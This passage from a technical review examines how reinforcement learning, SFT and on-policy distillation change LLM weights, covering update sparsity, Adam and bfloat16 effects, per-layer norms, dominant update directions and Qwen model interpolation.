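where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's probability and $z_v$ is the logit, the model's raw score for token $v$. The gradient on each logit is exactly the mismatch between the two models.

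Suppose there are only two tokens. The model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The SFT gradient on the first logit is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. In reinforcement learning, suppose the first token earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0. The log-probability gradient on the first logit is 0.1 when the model samples the first token and −0.9 when it samples the second. Multiplying each gradient by its reward and averaging over samples gives 0.9 × 1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0 × (−0.9) = 0.09. The mean reward is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so GRPO's advantages are +0.33 for the first token and −3 for the second, which raises the average gradient to 0.3.

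SFT does not always have the larger gradient. With a teacher at (0.85, 0.15), the SFT gradient would be only 0.05, below both reinforcement learning values. The argument from data therefore depends on how much the teacher and the model disagree, and is strongest where the model is confident and the teacher would write something else.

### What Adam does with the difference

Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent root-mean-square size. Multiplying every gradient by ten leaves the step almost unchanged, so a gradient of 0.7 doesn't move the weights eight times as far as one of 0.09. The step size depends much more on how consistent the gradient is from one step to the next. The table applies this to the first logit, treating it as a weight, with one sampled token per step.

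| Training signal | Average gradient | Root-mean-square gradient | Average Adam step, as a share of the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's tokens | 0.70 | 0.81 | 87% |
| Reward of 1 or 0 | 0.09 | 0.095 | 95% |
| GRPO advantage | 0.30 | 0.85 | 35% |

The smallest gradient gives the largest average step, because it hardly varies between samples. Larger batches would average out the noise and bring all three close to 100%.

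In real training, reinforcement learning seems much noisier than SFT. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared each new gradient with the running average of earlier ones. The cosine similarity was 0.997 in SFT, so successive steps pointed almost the same way, and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. If this held throughout a run of 1,000 steps, SFT would move a typical weight by up to 1,000 times the learning rate, while a purely random walk would move it by about 32 times the learning rate. Reinforcement learning can't be purely random, since the model improves, but a difference of this kind could produce a large gap in changed weights even at equal learning rates.

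The choice of optimiser also has a large effect. The same team replaced AdamW, the usual version of Adam, with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does no rescaling or averaging and needs a much larger learning rate. After GRPO on Qwen3-8B, 91.3% of the weights were unchanged with AdamW and 99.99% with SGD. The AdamW model averaged 69.5 over six benchmarks, and the SGD model averaged 70.0. The team conjectures that Adam amplifies small gradients that rounding would otherwise hide. Their count uses the fixed tolerance of 0.00001, so SGD may have made many changes too small to be counted. Still, the two runs had the same source of training text and the same kind of reward, so neither can explain the difference.

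### Tests that separate the method from the data

Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) tested whether the sparse updates came from reinforcement learning itself or from the text used in training. They reversed the usual pairing by using SFT on text close to the model's own and a preference method on text from other sources.

| Training | Text close to the model's own? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
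| SFT on the model's own filtered answers | yes | 91.2% |
| The same in repeated rounds (RAFT++) | yes | 69.4% |
| Ordinary SFT, Llama 3.1 8B | no | 6.8% |
| DPO without earlier SFT on such data, Llama 3.1 8B | no | 6.8% |
| DPO without earlier SFT on such data, Zephyr 7B | no | 7.7% |
| DPO after SFT on such data, Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 81.4% |

SFT can therefore leave most weights unchanged, and DPO can change nearly all of them. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that training on text close to the model's own distribution is a primary cause of sparse updates.

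The first row is a weaker crossover than it appears, because SFT on filtered samples is close to a simple form of reinforcement learning. If the filter keeps only right answers, the initial SFT gradient equals the policy gradient for a reward of 1 or 0, divided by the share of answers that are right. The second row fits the explanation less well. RAFT++ collects new samples from the updated model in each round, which should keep the training text closer to the model's own, yet it changed over three times as many weights as the single round did. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on public models for some comparisons and that several factors may interact. Differences in learning rate or training length could account for part of the pattern.

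They also found that the penalty for moving away from a reference model doesn't explain why most weights stay unchanged. GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. SimPO, a preference method with no such penalty, also gave sparse updates. Sparse updates don't require earlier SFT either, since R1-Zero skipped it and most of its weights were still unchanged.

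### A theory in three parts

Zhu and colleagues offer a fuller account, which they call the Three-Gate Theory. It begins with a limit on how far one step of reinforcement learning changes the model's output probabilities. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a small weight change $\Delta$, the divergence is about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$, where the matrix $F$ (the Fisher information) describes how strongly the outputs respond to each direction of change. If the divergence is at most $K$ and the response is at least $\mu$ in every direction of the update, then

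$$\|\Delta\|_2 \lesssim \sqrt{2K/\mu}.$$

RL can limit how far each update moves the output probabilities without an explicit KL penalty, because clipping the probability ratios has a similar effect. That would explain why removing the penalty made so little difference. But any sufficiently small SFT step also keeps the output probabilities close to their old values, so this limit helps explain the difference between the methods only if SFT takes larger steps.

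Second, Zhu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model's structure steers these limited steps away from its principal directions, the patterns with the largest singular values in each matrix, and towards directions of low curvature, where a change disturbs the outputs less. The theorems they prove here show that a small update can only slightly rotate the principal directions and change the singular values. That is true of a small update in any direction, so the claim about steering depends on experiments. Third, rounding hides the smallest changes.

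Curvature requires too much computation for models that write long answers, so Zhu and colleagues use principal weights as a proxy. These are the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of each weight matrix. Reinforcement learning changed fewer of them than chance would predict. Rounding alone would produce much of this effect, because principal weights tend to be large and rounding can erase small updates to large weights.

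Zhu and colleagues rely on the experiment described earlier for direct evidence of steering. Rearranging two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base reduced the overlap between runs in those layers to chance. In layer 25, they multiplied the value matrix by a rotation within each attention head and applied the matching rotation to the output matrix, so that the rotations cancelled. In layer 20, they also shuffled the heads.

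The loss of overlap is only weak evidence that curvature steers the updates. With plain SGD and exact arithmetic, training the rotated layer would produce the rotated version of the same update. The model would learn exactly the same thing at every step, but the changed entries would be in different places, so the overlap could still collapse.

The sparse-training tests come closer to showing that the choice of weights matters. Zhu and colleagues selected weights from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B before any reinforcement learning, froze the others and tracked how quickly the model's output probabilities moved from their starting values. They moved most slowly when only the half of the weights with the highest principal scores was trained. Training the non-principal and small weights, roughly 70% of the total, followed the full run most closely and reached comparable accuracy. Rounding may again contribute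 to these differences. The random selection of similar size described earlier lost less than two points on average, so the choice of weights is not critical for accuracy.

A further test avoids some of this problem. LoRA trains small added matrices, called adapters, instead of the original weights, and a variant called PiSSA starts these matrices from the principal directions. If reinforcement learning works best away from those directions, PiSSA should have no advantage. PiSSA gave no clear gain over LoRA across three adapter sizes and three learning rates on the same distilled model, and it often collapsed at the higher rates. This result is consistent with the theory's second part, though an unstable starting point for the adapters could also explain the collapses.

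### A teacher's signal on the student's own text

On-policy distillation lets researchers separate the teacher's signal from the source of the text, because the student model writes an answer and the teacher assigns a probability to each token in it. Developers now use this method widely. Yu and colleagues list Qwen3, where it transfers abilities from larger models to smaller ones, and DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, where it combines several specialised models into one.

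The usual objective is the reverse KL divergence, which weights disagreements by the student's probabilities. (The forward KL divergence weights them by the teacher's and has the same gradient as SFT on the teacher's tokens.) From the formula that Piskorz and colleagues give, the reverse KL gradient on logit $v$ is

$$\pi_\theta(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)} - D\right],$$

where $D$ is the divergence itself. In the two-token case $D$ is about 1.15, and the gradient is 0.9 × (1.50 − 1.15), or about 0.32. That is close to GRPO's 0.3 and less than half of SFT's 0.7. With forward KL, however, the gradient would be 0.7 even if the student had written all the preceding text. At a given point in an answer, its size depends on the objective and the two sets of probabilities, whoever wrote the words before it.

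Two teams compared weights after on-policy distillation with weights after other training. The first four rows below come from Yu and colleagues, who used the fixed tolerance. The last three come from *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, which uses the relative tolerance.

| Starting model | Training | Peak learning rate | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT on DeepScaleR's answers | 0.00001 | 26.6% |
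| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | on-policy distillation from DeepScaleR | 0.000001 | 83.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT on JustRL's answers | 0.00001 | 29.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | on-policy distillation from JustRL | 0.000001 | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT on reasoning data | 0.00001 | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B after that SFT | on-policy distillation from Qwen3-32B | 0.000001 | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-8B after that SFT | GRPO | 0.000001 | 77.2% |

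The first pair has the same starting model, teacher and set of maths problems, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the text's source because the learning rates differ tenfold and SFT ran for longer. By a rough count from the published settings, SFT made about 3,200 updates and on-policy distillation about 530. That makes the learning rate summed over all updates about 30 times as large for SFT. SFT's total weight change, relative to the starting weights, was 17 times as large. The learning rate and the number of updates could explain the entire difference.

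The runs in the last two rows are better matched. Both started from the same model, trained on student-written answers to the same set of problems and used the same learning rate. On-policy distillation changed about twice as many weights as GRPO, in about 300 steps compared with 1,000. The batch sizes differ, but this is reasonable evidence that a signal on every token changes more weights than one reward per answer, even when the student writes the answers in both cases.

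JustRL, the teacher in the second pair, is evidence against the explanation from data. Its developers trained it from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO, so it learned from its own samples throughout. Yet Yu and colleagues found only 34.7% of its weights unchanged, not much more than after SFT on JustRL's answers.

The analysis of the Qwen3-8B models also applies Zhu and colleagues' tests to on-policy distillation and finds that it falls between SFT and GRPO on each test. After GRPO, 73% of the changed weights were among the smallest 30% in their matrices, compared with 54% after on-policy distillation and 32% after SFT. The reported shares of changed weights imply that GRPO changed roughly two-thirds of the small weights and about a tenth of the others. SFT changed almost all the weights, so its figure had to be close to 30% whatever the cause. The paper interprets the ordering as a relaxed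 version of the three-part theory, but rounding would also produce this ordering if the three methods made updates of different sizes.

Yu and colleagues repeated the subnetwork experiment and added a control, a random selection of the same number of weights. They retrained only the 17% of weights that on-policy distillation had changed in the first pair's student. The average score on two years of AIME problems peaked at 35.1%, compared with 35.5% for full training and 32.9% for the random selection. The starting model scored about 27%, so training the random selection still achieved roughly 70% of the improvement from full training.

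One marked difference between the methods in these experiments does not come from counting. About a fifth of the way through training Qwen3-8B, the researchers took the 16 strongest directions of each matrix's update and confined its later gradients to them. On-policy distillation continued almost as before, but SFT got worse. The stable rank of the distillation updates over time barely changed when the answers came from a source other than the current student, but it did change when GRPO's reward replaced most of the teacher's signal. By this measure, the training signal mattered more than the source of the text.

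### Learning rate as the main confound

Piskorz and colleagues independently varied the learning rate, the direction of the KL divergence, and whether the training text came from the teacher or the student. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, for 150 steps and with three random seeds per setting. Training left 85.3% to 89.6% of the weights unchanged at a learning rate of 0.00001, and 51.9% to 60.0% at 0.00005. In every matched comparison, training on the teacher's text left at least as many weights unchanged as training on the student's own.

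These teachers and students may have been too similar for the text to matter. The team partly addressed this by sampling from mixtures of the two models, and from distributions that exaggerated their differences by favouring tokens that the teacher found plausible and the student didn't. The share of unchanged weights still depended mostly on the learning rate. The result also held for Qwen models, without gradient clipping, and on maths problems with longer answers.

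These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that training on a model's own text is enough to make updates sparse, but they are weaker evidence about long reasoning. The teacher's answers averaged 94 to 135 tokens in the main tasks and 622 in the longer one, while R1 writes thousands. Differences between teacher and student could accumulate over a long answer. The study also compares only forms of distillation, so it doesn't test the effect of a reward at the same learning rate.

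Using equal learning rates in such a comparison might not be practical. Miahi and Belilovsky found that GRPO became unstable above a learning rate of about 0.000005, which is below the lowest rate DeepSeek used for its distilled models. If this holds generally, the steps are small partly because reinforcement learning requires it, and the method and the learning rate are not fully separate causes. Miahi and Belilovsky also trained on samples that were up to 31 steps out of date, and more than 98.5% of the stored weights still stayed the same at each step, so sparse updates do not require completely fresh samples.

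Existing comparisons of SFT and reinforcement learning for long reasoning usually use different learning rates, batch sizes, numbers of updates and numbers of tokens that carry a training signal for the two methods. Even the matched GRPO and SFT runs by Rajani and colleagues used different learning rates. A decisive experiment would train one base model with both methods on long answers, try several learning rates for each, and save 32-bit copies of the weights throughout training.

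### What the explanations imply about depth

None of these explanations predicts at which depth the weights will change most. In the two-token case, the gradients on the logits are, apart from sign, (0.7, −0.7) for SFT and (0.09, −0.09) for the simple reward, so they lie along the same line. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the logits back through the layers, so each layer's share of the total would be the same under both methods. With a real vocabulary and different texts, the shares could differ, but the argument gives no reason to expect more change in the middle layers than at either end.

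Zhu and colleagues' theory limits the change in each weight matrix to $\|\Delta W\|_F \le \sqrt{2\delta_W/\mu_W}$, where $\delta_W$ is the matrix's share of the permitted output change and $\mu_W$ is its curvature. If curvature were lower in the middle layers, those layers could change more. But the theory doesn't specify how either quantity varies with depth, and the principal-weight proxy can't be used to compare layers because it ranks entries within one matrix. The predictions Zhu and colleagues test concern a pattern inside each matrix.

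Studies disagree about whether weight changes are concentrated at particular depths. In the student distilled from DeepScaleR, Yu and colleagues found visible changes in all the main matrices throughout the network, and no one type of matrix dominated across layers. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that neither AdamW nor SGD concentrated its changes in particular layers. By contrast, *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that most changed weights were in the intermediate layers of 7-billion-parameter models. This was true for both reinforcement learning and SFT, so the pattern wouldn't distinguish the two methods even if it were general. The paper also reports that the updates of two reinforcement learning models were almost orthogonal in nearly every layer, so two models can change at the same depth but in unrelated directions.

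## How far and in which directions each layer moves

Update norms can show differences between layers that don't appear in counts of changed weights. In the closest comparison of reinforcement learning and SFT, both moved the query and key matrices of the middle layers most, and SFT also made large changes to the middle-layer MLPs. That result comes from one model, and other studies found different patterns. The distance a matrix moves is also a poor guide to how much the model's output changes, which depends far more on the direction of the move.

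### How far whole models move

Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, divided the norm of each model's weight update by the norm of its starting weights.

| Training | Model | Update norm as a share of the starting norm |
|---|---|---|
| Late stretches of pretraining | Olmo-3-7B | 37–38% |
| SFT | Olmo-3-7B | 15–16% |
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning from the base model (five runs) | Olmo-3-7B | 0.06–0.15% |

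SFT and distillation moved these models' weights about 80 to 250 times as far as reinforcement learning did. The training recipes differ in many ways, so this ratio doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

Rounding in the stored weights seems to affect the norm of the weight change less than it affects the number of changed weights. Shiromani reran the DPO stage of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model twice and kept the results in 32-bit precision. The two runs moved the weights by 0.0859% and 0.0855% of the starting norm. The released model is stored in bfloat16, and 47.9% of its weights show no change, but its overall movement was still 0.0852%. A weight that crosses a rounding boundary jumps to the next value bfloat16 can store, which probably makes up for the weights that appear not to move.

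### A matched comparison on OLMo-2

Rajani and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, in two runs on questions from a set of 91,000 school-level maths problems. One run used GRPO and the other used SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers to the same questions. Both runs used the same batch size, prompt, random seed and learning-rate schedule. They saved 20 checkpoints from each run and computed a normalised update norm for each of the seven matrices in every layer.

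After GRPO, the largest updates were in the query and key matrices of the middle layers, while the value and output matrices changed less. Rajani and colleagues therefore suggest that GRPO may change which tokens attention heads attend to (through the queries and keys) but not the information they pass on.

SFT also moved the middle-layer query and key matrices a lot, but its updates were much larger overall than GRPO's. In the MLPs, the changes were very small in the early layers and larger around the middle. On MATH500 text, the SFT model's token probabilities moved away from the starting model's early in training and then levelled off, while the GRPO model's moved gradually and levelled off much closer to the starting model's.

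The main confound is the learning rate, which was 0.000001 for GRPO and 0.00005 for SFT. SFT's larger norms could come largely from this fiftyfold difference. When Rajani and colleagues raised GRPO's rate to 0.00001, its accuracy reward collapsed after about 100 steps. Tighter limits on each update made training somewhat more stable but lowered every benchmark score. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) provides some evidence that the method matters too. It also reports much larger updates from SFT, and at least some of its comparisons used equal learning rates.

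A higher learning rate might explain the MLP pattern. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) found that, at least in LoRA training, the learning rate affects the direction of an update as well as its size. A higher rate could therefore change how the update is distributed across layers, rather than enlarging the changes in every layer equally.

The GRPO run is also weak evidence about long reasoning, because there is little sign that the model learned to reason at length. The starting model had already gone through RLVR, so the run shows the effect of a further round. Rajani and colleagues capped GRPO answers at 1,500 tokens because of memory limits, while the R1 examples for SFT could run to 4,096 tokens including the question. Answer lengths stayed stable during GRPO, the gain on MATH500 was modest, and both trained models still solved almost no AIME problems.

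The peak in the query and key matrices may also depend on the architecture. OLMo-2 normalises its queries and keys before comparing them, so the overall scale of those matrices has little effect on the output, and their weights may change more freely. Rajani and colleagues don't specify whether they divided the norms by the size of each matrix or by its starting norm. Dividing by the starting norm would give higher values to matrices with small weights. The researchers also ran each method with only one seed and caution that the norms are a rough first indication of which components change.

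Numerical precision could also have distorted the profile. Shiromani shows that if a trainer applies Adam's updates directly to bfloat16 weights, with no 32-bit copy, any weight larger than about 256 to 512 times the learning rate never moves. At GRPO's learning rate, that would freeze every weight above roughly 0.0005, and the update norms would mostly show where the small weights are. Rajani and colleagues trained in bfloat16, but their software, DeepSpeed, normally keeps a 32-bit copy, so this may not have happened.

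### Even counts and uneven norms

A peak in update size in the middle layers is consistent with the earlier finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that sparsity is similar in nearly all layers. Suppose training changes 20% of the query weights in both layer 3 and layer 16, by 0.0001 each in layer 3 and by 0.0003 each in layer 16. The sparsity is 80% in both layers, but the update norm is three times as large in layer 16.

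Adam can produce this pattern because its steps add up to a larger movement in matrices whose gradients are more consistent. The query and key matrices in the middle layers may have had more consistent gradients than other matrices, even though training updated every layer.

The two findings also come from different models and training methods, so they may not conflict. Runwal and colleagues counted the changed weights in each type of matrix in Granite and found that reinforcement learning changed a smaller share of the query weights than of the value or output weights. The ranking by norm in OLMo-2 is the reverse.

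### Training or freezing the matrices that moved most

Rajani and colleagues tested whether the largest updates are also the most important, in which case training only the matrices that receive them should preserve most of the benefit. They repeated SFT with everything frozen except the query and key matrices, which receive the largest updates. The MATH500 score fell below the starting model's. The score on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, dropped much less than it had after full SFT, but every other benchmark score got noticeably worse.

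The query and key matrices hold only about a sixth of the weights in each OLMo-2 layer, so the restricted run may have had too few trainable weights. Still, training only the matrices with the largest changes wasn't enough to produce the gains from SFT.

Rajani and colleagues suspected that large changes to middle-layer MLPs had damaged the model's factual knowledge, so in a second run they froze the MLPs in layers 20 to 26 out of 32. They chose these layers because causal tracing suggested that they were important for recalling facts. This method corrupts a prompt about a fact and measures how much restoring one layer's original activations helps the model recall it. The frozen layers lie above the middle of the model.

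The MATH500 score was stable, the GSM8K score fell slightly less than after full SFT, and the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose above the starting model's. Scores on the remaining benchmarks were poor. No control run froze a different seven MLPs, so even the improvement on GPQA-Diamond can't be attributed to these particular layers.

### Other profiles by depth

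*Learning to Foresee* compares layer-by-layer norms in Qwen3-8B-Base after reinforcement learning and after on-policy distillation, where the teacher is usually the reinforcement learning model. Reinforcement learning moved the bottom and top layers substantially more than distillation did. The distilled student reached similar accuracy with less movement in those layers, so the paper describes much of the extra movement as redundant.

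The paper also cites its sliding-window test as evidence, in which the updates helped least near the bottom and top of the model. The windows covered up to 17 layers in the middle but only 9 at the very bottom. This difference alone would make the bottom layers look less useful, but it wouldn't explain the smaller gains at the top.

In SFT for reasoning, early layers may move more than the OLMo-2 profile suggests. *NormTune* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA and two similar methods that train a limited number of added weights. On reasoning tasks, these methods made much smaller updates than full fine-tuning, and the gap was widest in the early layers. The early layers showed no such gap on other kinds of tasks. The comparison doesn't establish whether full fine-tuning moved the early layers more than the other layers.

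These profiles don't peak at a common depth. *PRISM* also found no single band of layers with most of the change in either of its models. Of the two measurements of R1-Distill models in this section, one is for a whole model and the other is an average over matrices, so they can't show whether distillation has a typical profile by depth.

### Nearly full rank, but with a few strong directions

Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning updates had on average about 99% of the maximum possible rank, so almost none of their singular values (the strengths of the separate directions) were zero. Most of those values can still be very small, so this result need not conflict with the work on dominant directions.

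*Learning to Foresee* reports that in reinforcement learning on the 8-billion-parameter model, the strongest 1% of directions held 88.5% of the update norm on average. Yet the effective rank, which gives weaker directions less weight but still counts them, was 2,754. The same matrix can have both properties. For example, if an update has 4,096 directions, 41 with a strength of 19 and the rest with a strength of 1, it has full rank and an effective rank of about 3,000, but the strongest 41 directions hold 89% of its norm.

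Even if the true update had rank 1, rounding to bfloat16 would move some entries to the next stored value and leave others unchanged, and this scattered error would almost certainly make the stored update full rank. A rank at 99% of the maximum therefore doesn't show that training used thousands of directions.

The weak directions could still be more than noise. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) found one very large singular value in each update, followed by a rapid drop and then a long, almost linear decline. The paper concludes that training produced this long tail systematically. The shape alone doesn't establish this, because the singular values of a square matrix of random numbers also decline almost linearly for most of their range.

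In *Learning to Foresee*, adding only the strongest 10% of the reinforcement learning update's directions to R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B raised accuracy from 23.3% to 40.3%. Adding only the weakest 50% raised it from 23.3% to around 30%.

### Keeping only the strongest direction

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, went further and kept only the pattern with the largest singular value, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$, from each matrix's update $\Delta W$. They scaled this pattern up until its norm matched that of the full update, then added it to the starting model. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 as a percentage of the fully trained model's, and includes DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

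| Training | Average update norm | Top direction's share of the norm | Relative accuracy with the top direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation (R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56.4% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62.3% |
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% |

Across the reinforcement learning models, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, the top directions recovered an average of 99.17% of the fully trained accuracy. This figure slightly overstates how much of the improvement from training they recovered, because a model can have much of its final accuracy early in training. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 62.3% on MATH500 after 5% of its DAPO training and 81.0% at the end, so it already had 77% of its final accuracy at the earlier point.

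If the top direction holds 19.3% of the norm, the rescaling in this test makes it about five times as strong as it was in the trained model. Accuracy rose quickly as Cai and colleagues increased the strength and peaked at about 70% of the full norm, so the direction would probably do much less at its original strength. The experiment shows that one amplified direction per matrix can be enough. In the trained model, the other directions may supply much of the same effect, since several of them also improved reasoning when Cai and colleagues added each one alone.

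The near-zero scores for SFT and distillation are harder to interpret. They must be far below the starting models' scores, so the test damaged those models rather than just failing to improve them. In the distilled model, the test made one direction of an already very large update about eight times as strong. Even when only the weakest 10% of directions were discarded, relative accuracy was just 46.8% for SFT and 23.3% for distillation. Some other part of the update, such as changes to the embeddings, may have been missing from the reconstructed models. The scores therefore don't establish that the benefits of distillation are spread over thousands of directions.

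The norms in the table also disagree with the paper's text, which describes SFT and distillation updates as one to two orders of magnitude larger than those from reinforcement learning, while the table implies about three. The shares also differ from those in the later *Learning to Foresee*, which has the same first two authors. The earlier paper reports 36.5% of the norm in the top 1% of directions for DAPO, while the later one reports 88.5% for reinforcement learning on the 8-billion-parameter model. These figures suggest quite different degrees of concentration, since a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would have about 20% of its norm in those directions.

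The test adds one direction per matrix, so its changes are spread through the model rather than confined to one location. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it adds 252 directions, seven in every layer.

### What changes during training, and in which layers

Cai and colleagues also tracked each matrix's top direction through training and fitted a straight line relating it to the model's accuracy. The fit was generally best in the MLPs of the middle and upper layers and worse in attention. They suggest this is because the upper layers are closer to the source of the reward signal. But a good fit doesn't show that a matrix improves reasoning, because accuracy rises during most of training and any direction that drifts steadily will fit it well.

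They then ranked the matrices by this fit and added the top directions for about a third of them at a time. Accuracy gradually declined as they moved from the best-fitting matrices to the worst. This is better evidence that the matrices differ in importance, and it gives some support to the idea that the middle and upper MLPs matter more. But each group could include matrices from any depth, so the experiment doesn't compare layer bands.

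The straight-line relationship allows some forecasting. Cai and colleagues used the first 40% of a DAPO run to predict an update that averaged 53.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 53.4% for the full run. The predictions for GRPO and RLOO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, fell about two points short. The fits used test accuracy on MATH500, which is one of the six benchmarks.

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reports a similar result for three models, but its "rank-1" appears to describe the path the weights take through training. If a matrix moves along a straight line from one checkpoint to the next, the path has rank 1 even when the update has full rank. The paper estimates this line from the first 125 steps and extrapolates to step 500 or 1,000. If the path were perfectly straight, each layer's share of the total movement would stay constant.

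*Learning to Foresee* found that the top direction of the update at the start of reinforcement learning had little similarity to the final one. In on-policy distillation the similarity was much higher, reaching 0.9 in some intermediate layers. When the researchers scaled distillation updates from 10% of the way through training up to their final norms, the model recovered about 80% of the final performance. In a worked example, the scaled model also wrote more reasoning steps, so the length of its reasoning may depend partly on how far the weights move in a direction that training finds early.

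Reinforcement learning may work partly by changing how the model begins its response. Cai and colleagues had a base model continue from the first 20 tokens written by a model with only the top directions added. The base model's accuracy approached that of the fully trained model. Training may therefore need to change only a few early choices for the base model to use reasoning it could already do.

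### Why norms are a poor guide to effect

Reinforcement learning and SFT can change the weights in almost unrelated directions. In the LoRA experiments of *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, nearly all of the GRPO update was orthogonal to the SFT update when the model generated fresh answers during training. But two SFT-type runs with different seeds also had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate, and models with weights between the two performed about as well as either. A large angle between two updates therefore doesn't show that the model learned different things from them.

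Shiromani measured the effect of direction more directly by comparing a small step along each update with random steps of the same size. He computed how much each step changed the model's next-token probabilities on a mixture of web, chat, maths and code text. For reinforcement learning from the Olmo-3 base model, a step along the update changed the probabilities 388 to 1,508 times as much as a random step. For SFT, the ratio was only about 5.5. Part of this gap reflects how far the weights moved, since the ratio fell with distance in every controlled SFT run.

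Two further comparisons show that an update can have the same sparsity and norm in every layer as a successful one and still do almost nothing, which limits what heat maps of changed weights can show. In the first, the random step had the same norm in each matrix as the real reinforcement learning update, but the real update still had 442 to 1,630 times the effect. Matching the norms therefore did not make a random change more effective. In the second, Shiromani kept every change at its original position and size but randomised its sign, and the effect fell by a factor of 354 to 1,226.

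Studies that randomly delete parts of an update seem to disagree about whether the changes from SFT or reinforcement learning are more redundant. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* found that deleting part of an SFT update left accuracy about the same, while deleting part of a reinforcement learning update clearly reduced it. Shiromani deleted 90% of the changes from an RLVR update and made the rest ten times as large. This shifted the model's output by only 2% of the amount the whole update had, whereas updates like those from SFT broke down at the same deletion rate. The results may not contradict each other, because the studies used different measures and Shiromani's rescaling preserved the average size of each change.

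## Copying or blending only some layers between two trained models

The size of a weight change is a poor predictor of its effect, so researchers also test layers more directly by moving weights from one trained model into another and seeing how the output changes. In one pair of Qwen models, blending only the last two-thirds of the layers is enough to give every answer an explicit thinking section. But the early layers also contribute, and part of the pattern comes from a sharp threshold in how much of the thinking model goes into the blend. Experiments that copy layers from distilled models give conflicting results about which layers help most.

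### Blending two whole models

Interpolation takes a weighted average of two models with the same architecture, weight by weight:

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{Instruct}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{Thinking}}.$$

A coefficient $\lambda$ of 0 gives the first model, 1 gives the second, and 0.5 gives the midpoint. No further training takes place.

In *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) blended two 4-billion-parameter models that Qwen released as a pair. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 writes a thinking section before its answer, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 doesn't. For each blend they recorded the thinking ratio, the share of responses that contain the token closing the thinking section. The table gives their results on AIME 2025, with 64 answers per problem.

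| Coefficient | Thinking ratio | Mean score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Instruct) | 0% | 46.6 | 15,097 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 52.2 | 16,794 |
| 0.4 | 1.4% | 55.8 | 12,448 |
| 0.5 | 59.6% | 62.5 | 11,189 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 71.0 | 12,681 |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 80.5 | 17,574 |
| 1 (Thinking) | 99.9% | 80.4 | 22,813 |

The thinking ratio rises from almost zero to 100% between coefficients of 0.4 and 0.6, while the score rises more gradually. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) found the same jump with the same two models. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, the ratio was 0% at a coefficient of 0.3, 64% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

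The position of the jump depends on the models and the problem. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the ratio at a blending weight of 0.5 was 83% on primary-school word problems but 54% on AIME 2025. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 pair, Wu and colleagues measured a ratio on AIME 2025 of 0% at 0.5, 48.1% at 0.6 and 100% at 0.8. When they blended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the jump fell between 0.4 and 0.8.

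Such a steep jump complicates tests of individual layers, because if a blend is close to the threshold, a small extra contribution from any layers could raise the ratio by tens of percentage points.

### Blending one third of the layers at a time

Wu and colleagues then applied a coefficient of 0.8 to some of the 36 layers and kept the Instruct weights in the rest. The table below gives the average coefficient over all 36 layers, which the paper does not report.

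| Layers blended at 0.8 | Average coefficient | Thinking ratio | Mean score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 0.27 | 0% | 42.5 | 32,151 |
| 12–23 | 0.27 | 10.6% | 54.7 | 20,679 |
| 24–35 | 0.27 | 31.2% | 51.4 | 14,987 |
| 0–23 | 0.53 | 48.1% | 59.1 | 18,044 |
| 12–35 | 0.53 | 100% | 69.5 | 13,159 |
| 0–35 (all) | 0.80 | 99.95% | 80.5 | 17,574 |

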